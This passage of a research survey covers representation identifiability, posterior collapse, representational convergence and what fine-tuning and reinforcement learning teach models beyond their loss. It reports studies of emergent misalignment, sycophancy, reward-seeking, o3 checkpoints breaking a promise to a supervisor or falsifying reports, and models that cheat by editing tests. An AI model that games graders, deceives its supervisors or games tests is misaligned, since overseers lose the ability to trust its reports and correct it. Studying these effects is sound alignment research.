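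The KL divergence multiplies each error in log-probability by the label's probability, so even large errors about very unlikely labels add almost nothing. The representation, however, depends on the unweighted log-probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined another distance between models that also counts errors about unlikely labels. They proved that if this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale where 1 means unrelated. When $M = 1{,}000$, this bound rules out unrelated representations only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.0005.

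The difference between near and exact agreement matters most when each input has only one correct output in the training data, as with a passage of text that occurs once. Nielsen and colleagues proved that in this case two models can both have losses arbitrarily close to zero while their representations are far from linearly related.

They also found rearranged representations in real training runs. They trained the same image classifier several times on CIFAR-10, using only two numbers for its final representation. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation measure was only 0.55. This shows that models with similar scores can have different representations. It doesn't show the same for models with nearly identical predictions, because the KL divergence between the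 runs was about 1.1 nats. Using two dimensions also makes such rearrangements more likely, since each of the ten clusters around a circle can have only two neighbours.

Larger networks may be more consistent. Nielsen and colleagues also trained networks to sort points on a plane into classes by their angle. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with accuracy above 90%. The wider networks made more similar predictions, as measured by the new distance, and had more similar representations. Since the loss does not require this similarity, it must come from the inductive bias of wider networks.

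### Earlier layers

Roeder's theorem covers only the final layer, but many claims about what a model represents concern earlier layers. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, March 2026) extends the theory to those layers. Its result assumes that every optimum of the objective gives the same outputs, and that the layers between the representation and the output do not distort small distances much.

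If those later layers preserved distances perfectly, two networks with the same outputs would also have the same distances between their earlier representations. One set of representations would then be a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, the copy is inexact, with an error of up to

$$\epsilon = c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L + L^2}$$

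where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for one of 10%, so the guarantee weakens quickly. It also assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure in real networks.

They tested the prediction on small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. Limiting the distortion in the reconstructing half made the compressed representations of separately trained autoencoders more similar. They also compared pairs of existing models that differed only in their training run. For two copies of Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters, the best linear map between their representations left an average error of 13% of the width of the representation space. For two image classifiers, the error was 17.5%. Separate runs therefore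 produce related representations, but not the exact linear copies that the theory predicts at the optimum.

Nelson and colleagues separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Representations are statistically identifiable if every successful training run gives the same ones, up to a simple transformation. They are structurally identifiable if they also match the hidden factors that produced the data. A model could learn the same mixture of pose and lighting in every run without separating the two.

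### A decoder that ignores its latent variable

A variational autoencoder can achieve a good score even if its latent variable carries no information. Its encoder turns an example $x$ into a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the latent variable, and its decoder turns $z$ back into a distribution over examples. The lower bound that training raises, called the evidence lower bound, is the right-hand side of

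$$\log p_\theta(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation term is high when the decoder can reconstruct $x$ from the encoder's $z$. The KL term penalizes making $z$ depend on $x$, since it is zero only when the encoder returns the fixed distribution $p(z)$ for every input. The bound is lower than the log-likelihood by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x))$, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the model's true posterior over $z$ given $x$.

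Suppose half the texts in a data set are about sport and half about cooking, and $z$ has two equally likely values. If the encoder uses $z$ to record the topic, the KL term is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The decoder then has the topic before the first word, which raises the log-probability of each text by 0.69 nats and offsets the KL term. A decoder that predicts each word from the previous ones reaches the same score without $z$, because it can infer the topic as it goes along.

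At the optimum, a model that uses $z$ and one that ignores it score equally. During training, though, any error by the encoder lowers the bound for the model that uses $z$. The model that ignores $z$ avoids this penalty because its encoder only has to return $p(z)$. Researchers call it posterior collapse when a model learns to ignore $z$.

*Avoiding Latent Variable Collapse with Generative Skip Models* (Dieng, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports equal scores with different internal representations in models trained on questions and answers from Yahoo. The score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. A latent dimension counts as active if the encoder's estimate for it varies noticeably between texts.

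| Model | Perplexity | KL term (nats) | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no latent variable | 61.60 | none | none |
| Standard variational autoencoder | 62.38 | 0.005 | 0 of 32 |
| With step-by-step refinement of the encoder's estimates | 59.85 | 5.47 | 14 of 32 |
| With refinement and skip connections | 60.87 | 15.05 | 32 of 32 |

The skip connections feed $z$ directly into later parts of the decoder. The perplexities differ by about 4% at most, while the number of active dimensions ranges from none to all. The version with the best perplexity uses fewer than half of its dimensions.

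More powerful decoders tend to use the latent variable less. When Dieng and colleagues increased the decoder's depth from one layer to nine in a model of handwritten digits, the bound improved from −89.6 to −83.1, but the number of active latent dimensions fell from 20 to 8. The collapse was only partial. In a similar model with 50 latent dimensions, a small classifier could still identify the digit from the latent variable 97.2% of the time, compared with 98.1% when the decoder had skip connections.

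### Why likelihood cannot pick out pose and lighting

Even if a decoder uses its latent variable, its coordinates may not mean anything by themselves. Suppose a model of faces has two latent coordinates, $z_1$ for pose and $z_2$ for lighting, drawn from independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

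$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians. A face with pose 1 and lighting 1 moves from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1.41)$, which is the same distance from the centre. If the decoder rotates the coordinates back before drawing the face, the model generates the same pictures with the same probabilities, but changing $z_1'$ now changes both pose and lighting. Rotating by any other angle also leaves the likelihood unchanged, so no amount of data can make it higher for the axes that people find meaningful.

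The evidence lower bound can sometimes favour one representation over others that otherwise score equally. Encoders usually treat the uncertainty in each coordinate as independent, which can fit some axes better than others, but the favoured axes need not be pose and lighting.

The problem also occurs with non-Gaussian factors. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains that one can convert any independent continuous factors into Gaussians, rotate them and convert them back. This produces a different set of independent factors that explains the data just as well. Finding the original factors requires extra information or assumptions. Some methods use labels or the time of each observation, and others use pairs of pictures in which only a few factors have changed.

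Nelson and colleagues rely on assumptions about the data instead. If the hidden factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and the process that turns them into pictures roughly preserves distances, then the standard method of independent component analysis can find the axes that match those factors after training. They applied it to ordinary autoencoders trained on four sets of pictures of simple scenes. This step raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65 on a measure of how far each coordinate captures a single factor. The best of three models designed for this purpose scored 0.59. The autoencoders' training objective was the same with and without this step, so the improvement came from the added assumptions.

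### Do large models converge anyway?

Although training objectives allow different representations, separately trained networks often learn similar ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They argue that fewer representations suit many tasks than a few, and that a large network is more likely to be able to reach the best one. They accept that different kinds of data may limit convergence, since touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

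"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, it took the ten pictures a vision model represented most similarly and the ten captions a language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption, then counted how many of those pictures and captions belonged together. Better language models had more matches with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks also resembled one another more than the weaker ones did.

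The overlap between pictures and text is small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of models in this test, or between one and two matches out of ten, compared with about 0.1 matches expected by chance. The score fell to 0.008 when the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, which gave each item much closer neighbours. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the test counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between pictures and text remained stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

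Missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the difference. On another set of pictures, longer captions improved the match between language and vision models only up to 100–250 words, and it stayed well below the match between two vision models. Among recent language models, the match also no longer rose with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

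The way researchers measure similarity can also exaggerate convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures give higher scores to wider networks even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have an advantage because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and with more layers, a high score is more likely to occur by chance. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and measured the best match that remained. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85, so they concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on an overall arrangement.

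*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison mixes two questions. Counting shared neighbours ignores exact distances, while the usual overall measures depend on them. The paper therefore introduces an overall measure that ignores distances. It joins all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links that two models have in common. This overlap also grew with model size after the correction. When the shared links also had to have similar lengths, the overlap shrank and the trend flattened. On this evidence, models converge much more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

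Some of the similarity between language models does not come from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained networks with random parameters looked more alike than trained ones, which suggests that their shared architecture makes them similar. Shared architecture is unlikely to explain the matches between pictures and captions, because the two networks receive completely different inputs.

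Roeder's theorem explains only part of the convergence. *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many networks are similar because their objectives are all versions of cross-entropy. But it also points out that the theory assumes unlimited data and complete training, and cannot account for the effects of architecture or starting parameters. The theorem compares models that predict the same outputs from the same inputs, so it does not cover a vision model paired with a language model. It also does not guarantee that models share nearest neighbours. The overlap between vision and language models must therefore come from what pictures and text have in common and from the networks' inductive biases.

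*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading of convergence, in which different models may arrive at a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data. Convergence would not show that the networks have found a single underlying reality, and the paper criticises that inference.

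## Traits picked up in fine-tuning that the loss does not mention

Developers often fine-tune a model on one kind of task, and people then use it for many others. The loss scores the model's outputs only on the training prompts, so it does not measure how the same parameter changes affect the model's answers to other prompts. These effects can be large. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code have given toxic answers in ordinary conversation, and models fine-tuned on lists of numbers have started naming cats as their favourite animal.

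### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant supplies code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, as the loss required, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

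Betley and colleagues ran two controls, and neither produced the effect. One used secure code, which rules out fine-tuning on code as the cause. The other used insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

The teaching control matters more here because the target outputs are the same. In both versions, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the insecure code a probability of 1 after the user's request. Only the request differs, but that difference changes how the model later answers unrelated questions, so the outputs scored by the loss don't alone determine what the model learns.

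A calculation like the one for the coin of unknown bias suggests why the request matters. Suppose 99% of the authors a model can imitate are careful and 1% are malicious. Asked for ordinary code, a careful author leaves a security hole once in a thousand times and a malicious one half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the author of a piece of insecure code is malicious is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.83$$

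If the user asks for insecure code to show to a class, both kinds of author might supply it equally often, in which case the chance that the author is malicious stays at 1%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because fine-tuning changes parameters by gradient steps and does not apply Bayes' rule. But a change that makes the model imitate malicious authors in general would lower the loss on every insecure example, and it would also affect the model's answers on other subjects.

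The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training rather than teaching it to be malicious. The teaching control rules out the simplest version, in which any practice at writing insecure code causes this erosion, but the erosion could still depend on how the code was requested.

Good behaviour can spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered, and the gains persisted when people tried to undo them with adversarial prompts.

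### Asking for the unwanted trait

If a request can account for bad behaviour, developers can add such a request on purpose, a technique called inoculation prompting. They instruct the model to show the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then leave that instruction out when they use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on insecure code. Throughout training, the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, described the assistant as malicious and evil. Afterwards, the models very rarely misbehaved when given no system prompt or one that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

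A second 2025 paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, includes an experiment in which training favoured answers that were both playful and brief. Playfulness was the wanted trait and brevity the unwanted one. The researchers split 3,372 instructions equally between training and testing. Training with neutral prompts taught both traits. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost as much playfulness but hardly any brevity.

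The paper explains this with a simple model. Suppose brevity runs from 0 to 10, the training favours answers at 8, and the language model normally answers at 2. Training with neutral prompts then pushes brevity up by 6. If an instruction to be brief already brings the language model to 7, training pushes brevity up by only 1, and some fraction of that change carries over to neutral prompts. The simple model assumes that this fraction is roughly constant, which the researchers consider their strongest assumption. It also predicts that if an instruction is too strong and brings the language model to 9, training will push brevity down. The researchers observed a case of this over-inoculation.

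Inoculation does not stop the model from learning the trait. In the insecure-code experiment, a system prompt reading "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. So did "You write insecure code", to some degree, and even "You write secure code". That last result is hard to explain if inoculation confines the trait to prompts that ask for it. Any mention of writing code may resemble the training examples closely enough to trigger the trait.

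### A preference passed on through numbers

The training data in emergent misalignment contain something bad, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. They call this subliminal learning. In one example, a language model, the teacher, is prompted to be obsessed with cats and then continues number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". A second model, the student, trains on these continuations, which never mention cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes acquires the preference anyway. One student, asked about its favourite animal, replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

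The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Schrodi and colleagues in Gemma-3-4B-it.

A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how a student could pick up a teacher's preference from numbers. Let $a$ be the model's liking for cats and $a + b$ be the number it outputs. Teacher and student both start at $a = b = 0$. The teacher then acquires a liking for cats, which moves it to $a = 1$, so it outputs 1. The student trains only to match that number. Gradient descent on squared error changes both of its parameters equally, so it ends at $a = b = 0.5$, with half the teacher's liking for cats. The setting $a = 0$, $b = 1$ would also match the number, without any liking for cats. The loss is zero in both cases, so the preference comes from the path that training takes.

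Now suppose the student's number is $b - a$ instead. Training the student to match the teacher then gives $a = -0.5$, $b = 0.5$, and its liking for cats falls. In a large network, different starting parameters can have the same effect as changing the formula, because they change how each parameter affects each output.

The argument extends to any network whose outputs change smoothly with its parameters. Let the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let a small change $\delta$ give the teacher its trait. The teacher's outputs on the training inputs change by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters. A small gradient step on the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's moves the student by $\Delta = \eta J^\top J \delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Then

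$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If $\delta$ was itself a gradient step on some loss, such as one for liking cats, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it the same, to first order. With different starting points, the student and teacher have different matrices $J$, and the product can be negative.

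This calculation covers only small steps, and it guarantees the direction of the student's change but not its size. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a change in its parameters. A teacher that was only given a prompt about cats has the same parameters as the student, so the calculation applies only to the extent that the prompt acts like a small change to them.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, which takes less compute than training the whole model. If that is right, the effect would not be a general result of learning from another model's outputs. The calculation could still hold, since an effect in the right direction may be too small to notice. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders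 cannot tell whether the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 results involved LoRA.

### Traits that spread with reward

Reinforcement learning takes outputs the model already produces and makes the highly rewarded ones more common. Any other trait those outputs share can become more common too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls this hitchhiking and describes it with the Price equation, which biologists use to study how traits spread under natural selection.

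Let $s(y)$ be the amount of some trait in output $y$, and let $T$ be its average over the model's outputs. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor $\omega(y)$. These factors average 1 over the old outputs, because the new probabilities must sum to 1. The change in the trait is therefore

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

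For example, suppose half the outputs have a trait, and a training step makes each of them 10% more likely and every other output 10% less likely. The covariance is then 0.05, and the trait rises from 50% to 55% of outputs. The full equation has a second term for traits defined by the model's internal activity, because a step can change the score of the same output.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any update, whatever the cause. It measures how much a trait has spread, but the explanation has to come from the reward. Soubki and colleagues ran a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They based the reward on an action's quality and added a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

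They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from a user, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. To test for sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong hints each and measured how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

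When a model can only guess among four options and the hint is right half the time, an answer that matches the hint scores 0.5 on average and any other answer scores 0.17. The two scores are equal when the hint is right a quarter of the time, and below that, training favours answers that differ from the hint. So following the hint here directly raises the score of a model that is bad at arithmetic, unlike the trait in the simulation, which was only carried along by training.

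Doing the sum and ignoring the hint is still optimal, and earns 1 every time. If the hints are right half the time, a model that always copies them earns only 0.5 on average. Its sycophancy therefore comes from the path training took, and we could not have predicted it from the reward's optimum. A KL penalty can make such a trait part of the optimum, because the optimal model then keeps some of the reference model's habits.

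The starting model matters for a similar reason. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training amplifies whichever of two equally rewarded behaviours the model showed more often at the start. Sinha and colleagues' equation for mode collapse implies the same effect.

Training can also select among the computations that produce outputs. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) discusses an account in which "cognitive patterns" gain or lose influence during training. These patterns are computations inside a model that influence its actions. One example would be working out what earns reward and then doing it.

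### Selected by reward or seeking it

A model can earn high rewards without any internal representation of reward. *Physics of RL* points out that, in the extreme case, the model could have memorised a good action for every training environment. Reward explains why the model has its habits, but those habits may concern only code or arithmetic.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is information the model has absorbed and can act on. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what they intend. More training of the same kind cannot distinguish between the two, because both receive the maximum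 score.

To separate the influence of the grader's preferences from that of the users', Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about each. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and the users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then write code in different styles, the difference shows whose preference has more influence.

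The swap deals with a problem that spoiled their first attempts. A model that learns only that graders like a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. Making the two preferences conflict rules out that explanation. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so a model could not pick up the style by imitating models in the text.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which started from one that already favoured the grader.

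The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and invented EU laws. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence relative to each of the others grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Pairings without the grader changed much less, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any authority they read about.

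Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its coding task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

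| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about 68 times as high when it was given documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing as when the documents described one that rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the odds were about twice as high. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it was given any documents as it did with the documents about rewarding finishing, so the difference came from the honesty documents reducing its dishonesty. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

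Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, a safety research group, trained them on coding tasks. In a comparison of two ways to build a list in Python, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. The documents did not mention the cheating methods, so the difference suggests that these models had learned more than a few tricks for passing tests.

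Such training can also cause the broad misbehaviour seen with insecure code. Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which rewarding models for cheating made them misbehave on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting reduced this misbehaviour, but Højmark and colleagues also cite Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common remedies can hide it so that it appears only with particular triggers.

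Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and found that neither explained the results. A bias in the documents could make one authority more persuasive at every checkpoint, but it could not explain a change between checkpoints fine-tuned on the same documents. Side effects of the fine-tuning are harder to rule out, because every measurement uses an altered copy of the model. The evidence for growth during training also comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks.

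Højmark and colleagues cite other evidence that does not depend on invented documents. Anthropic reported that suppressing its model Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward.

### When reward-seeking should win

*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to ask when training should favour reward-seeking over skills that work in one environment. Let $p$ be the chance that the model reasons about reward on a given attempt, $r$ its average reward when it does, and $\ell$ its average reward when it relies on local skill. Its overall average is

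$$R = p\,r + (1-p)\,\ell$$

The post treats $p$, $r$ and $\ell$ as probabilities and lets training change their log-odds. If training follows the gradient of $R$, the log-odds of $p$ grow at a rate of $p(1-p)(r - \ell)$, and those of $\ell$ grow at a rate of $(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$. With $p = 0.01$, $r = 0.8$ and $\ell = 0.4$, these rates are about 0.004 and 0.24. The log-odds of $\ell$ therefore grow about 60 times as fast, and the local skill catches up before reward-seeking becomes noticeably more common.

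Now suppose the model trains in many such environments, and what it learns about seeking reward carries over fully between them, while local skills don't carry over at all. With 60 environments, the two rates start out equal. With 300, reward-seeking takes over before the local skills have improved much. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over.

The result depends on reward-seeking having an initial advantage and carrying over between environments at least as well as local skills do. The post's author calls several other assumptions unrealistic, including the sharp division of attempts into two kinds. One commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied environments might therefore favour general reasoning as much as attention to the grader.

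Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They hope such measurements will give researchers a shared way to compare and test explanations, most of them still qualitative, of why traits spread.

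*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Using the contrastive method, it found no growth in reward-seeking. This shows at least that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not always produce a measurable increase. The reason is unclear. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the documents had too little effect. If the toy model is right, Olmo 3's training may also have been too uniform for reward-seeking to give an advantage.

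## Whether the objective says what a model is, or what its states are about

A model can earn high rewards without representing reward, so its training objective is an uncertain guide to what goes on inside it. People still use the objective to say what language models are. Some conclude that training on prediction makes them shallow, and others that it makes them simulators of whatever produced their training text. Philosophers also ask what makes a model's internal state about a board game or the weather instead of just about words. Some think the answer depends on the model's training, and others think it depends mainly on how people use the model.

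### "Just a next-token predictor"

The phrase correctly describes a language model's output and its pretraining, the first stage of training. It fits less well after reward-based fine-tuning, because the model's probabilities no longer estimate how a typical text would continue. People who say "just" usually also mean that the model only learns which words tend to follow which, and so does not really think.

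Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, says that describing an AI as just a next-token predictor confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about either of those. Many neuroscientists also believe that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensations, and the person isn't thinking about that either. Similarly, training on prediction can produce mechanisms that do not look like guessing from word frequencies.

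Alexander's example is how Anthropic's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is next-token prediction, because a line break is a token. The model has to compare the number of characters so far with the usual line length. Anthropic's researchers found that it places the counts along curves that wind through six dimensions and compares them by rotating the curves. A separate feature for every possible count would take up too much room, and a single number would be too imprecise. Cross-entropy rewarded the correct prediction but did not specify how the model should represent or compare the counts.

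This is a good reply to anyone who infers shallow methods from a predictive objective, but it does not establish that the methods are deep. Alexander says the inside of a language model probably looks like a model of the world, much as a person's thinking does. That has to be checked for each network. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits made excellent predictions, but even after a little fine-tuning it could not estimate gravitational forces.

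### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that the training objective does not limit a model trained on human writing to the capabilities of the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The author only had to pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model predicting the text sees 8633 before the factors, so it has to factor that number to give 89 a high probability. Multiplying very long primes is still easy, but factoring their product is far harder.

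Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, which the author only had to report. People make mistakes without trying, but a model can predict those mistakes well only if it has learned which ones a given person tends to make.

So the lowest possible cross-entropy would require abilities that no author has, but trained models are a long way from that optimum. One reply to Yudkowsky describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet a player who can't break it still wins a third of the time by moving at random. What a real model learns depends on which improvements in prediction were within its reach.

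Yudkowsky also makes a weaker argument, that language models probably don't think like people because their task is different and harder. Another reply points out that a system with limited resources will favor methods of prediction that use few of them, and that the most efficient way to predict someone's systematic errors may be to go through the same steps that led to them. A human-like method and an alien one satisfy the objective equally well if both give the same probabilities.

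### Simulators and imperfect predictors

The essay "Simulators", by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes language models by considering what predictive training would produce at its optimum. A perfect predictor gives every continuation the probability it has under the process that produced the data. Sampling from it one token at a time therefore simulates that process, much as repeatedly applying the laws of physics simulates a physical system. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra.

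The distinction is useful when people ask what a model wants. If a model writes a story about a detective and a thief, it produces the plans of both, but the goals belong to the characters, and the model may well end the story with the thief in prison. According to janus, a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence up to its own, provided it has really learned the predictive objective.

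*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* first objects to the idea that the model runs one particular simulation. Its example is a news story that opens with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. An OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90% to the story coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, but presumably could not tell which of the newspaper's writers wrote it. The model's prediction covers all of them, just as the best prediction for a coin of unknown bias covers the possible biases.

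For a perfect predictor, sampling each token from the combined prediction gives the same distribution over stories as choosing a writer at random, with the right probabilities, and letting that writer produce the whole story. The distinction still matters for claims about the model's internal states, because the model need not have settled on a writer.

The post's other objection concerns models that predict well but imperfectly. Take a good language model and add a token that never occurs in real text. Give this token a probability of 1% at every step, scale down the others to make room, and have the model repeat the new token forever once it has appeared. On real text, the loss rises by only

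$$-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01 \text{ nats per token}$$

When the model generates text, though, the chance that the token has appeared after $n$ tokens is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 63% after 100 tokens and 99.996% after 1,000. Nearly every long output therefore could not have come from the data. Real text never contains the token, so the training loss does not depend on what the model does after generating it. The model could repeat the token or do something else.

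A second example requires no increase in loss. Suppose every training text begins with 30 tokens that are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, which are random. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text but, in practice, impossible to reverse. A network can check whether the two halves match in real data, but when it writes its own text, it cannot find a second half that matches the first. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random guess would succeed about once in $10^{141}$ attempts. A mismatch therefore reliably shows that the network wrote the text, and after one it could write anything without affecting its training loss.

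Only a perfect predictor avoids this, because it would reverse the hash. Yudkowsky also uses hashes as an example of text that is easier to write than to predict. This difference in difficulty makes perfect prediction very demanding, and it also leaves an imperfect model's own writing partly unconstrained.

These are constructed cases, and no one has shown that ordinary training produces models like them. The post mentions that language models sampled without adjustment often fell into repetitive loops, though its author was not confident that this was the same problem. Either way, a low loss does not show that a model's outputs resemble a simulation of its data. The description is weaker still for chatbots, because fine-tuning on rewards changes the optimum itself.

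### What makes a state about something

Even if researchers know exactly how a network counts characters, they can still ask whether the curves are about the number of characters or the chance of a line break. Both are correlated with the same activity, so researchers can't use correlation to decide between them.

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. The usual example is a frog whose brain responds the same way to a passing fly as to any other small dark object that passes. Frogs have this response because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so on this view it represents flies, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as a fly.

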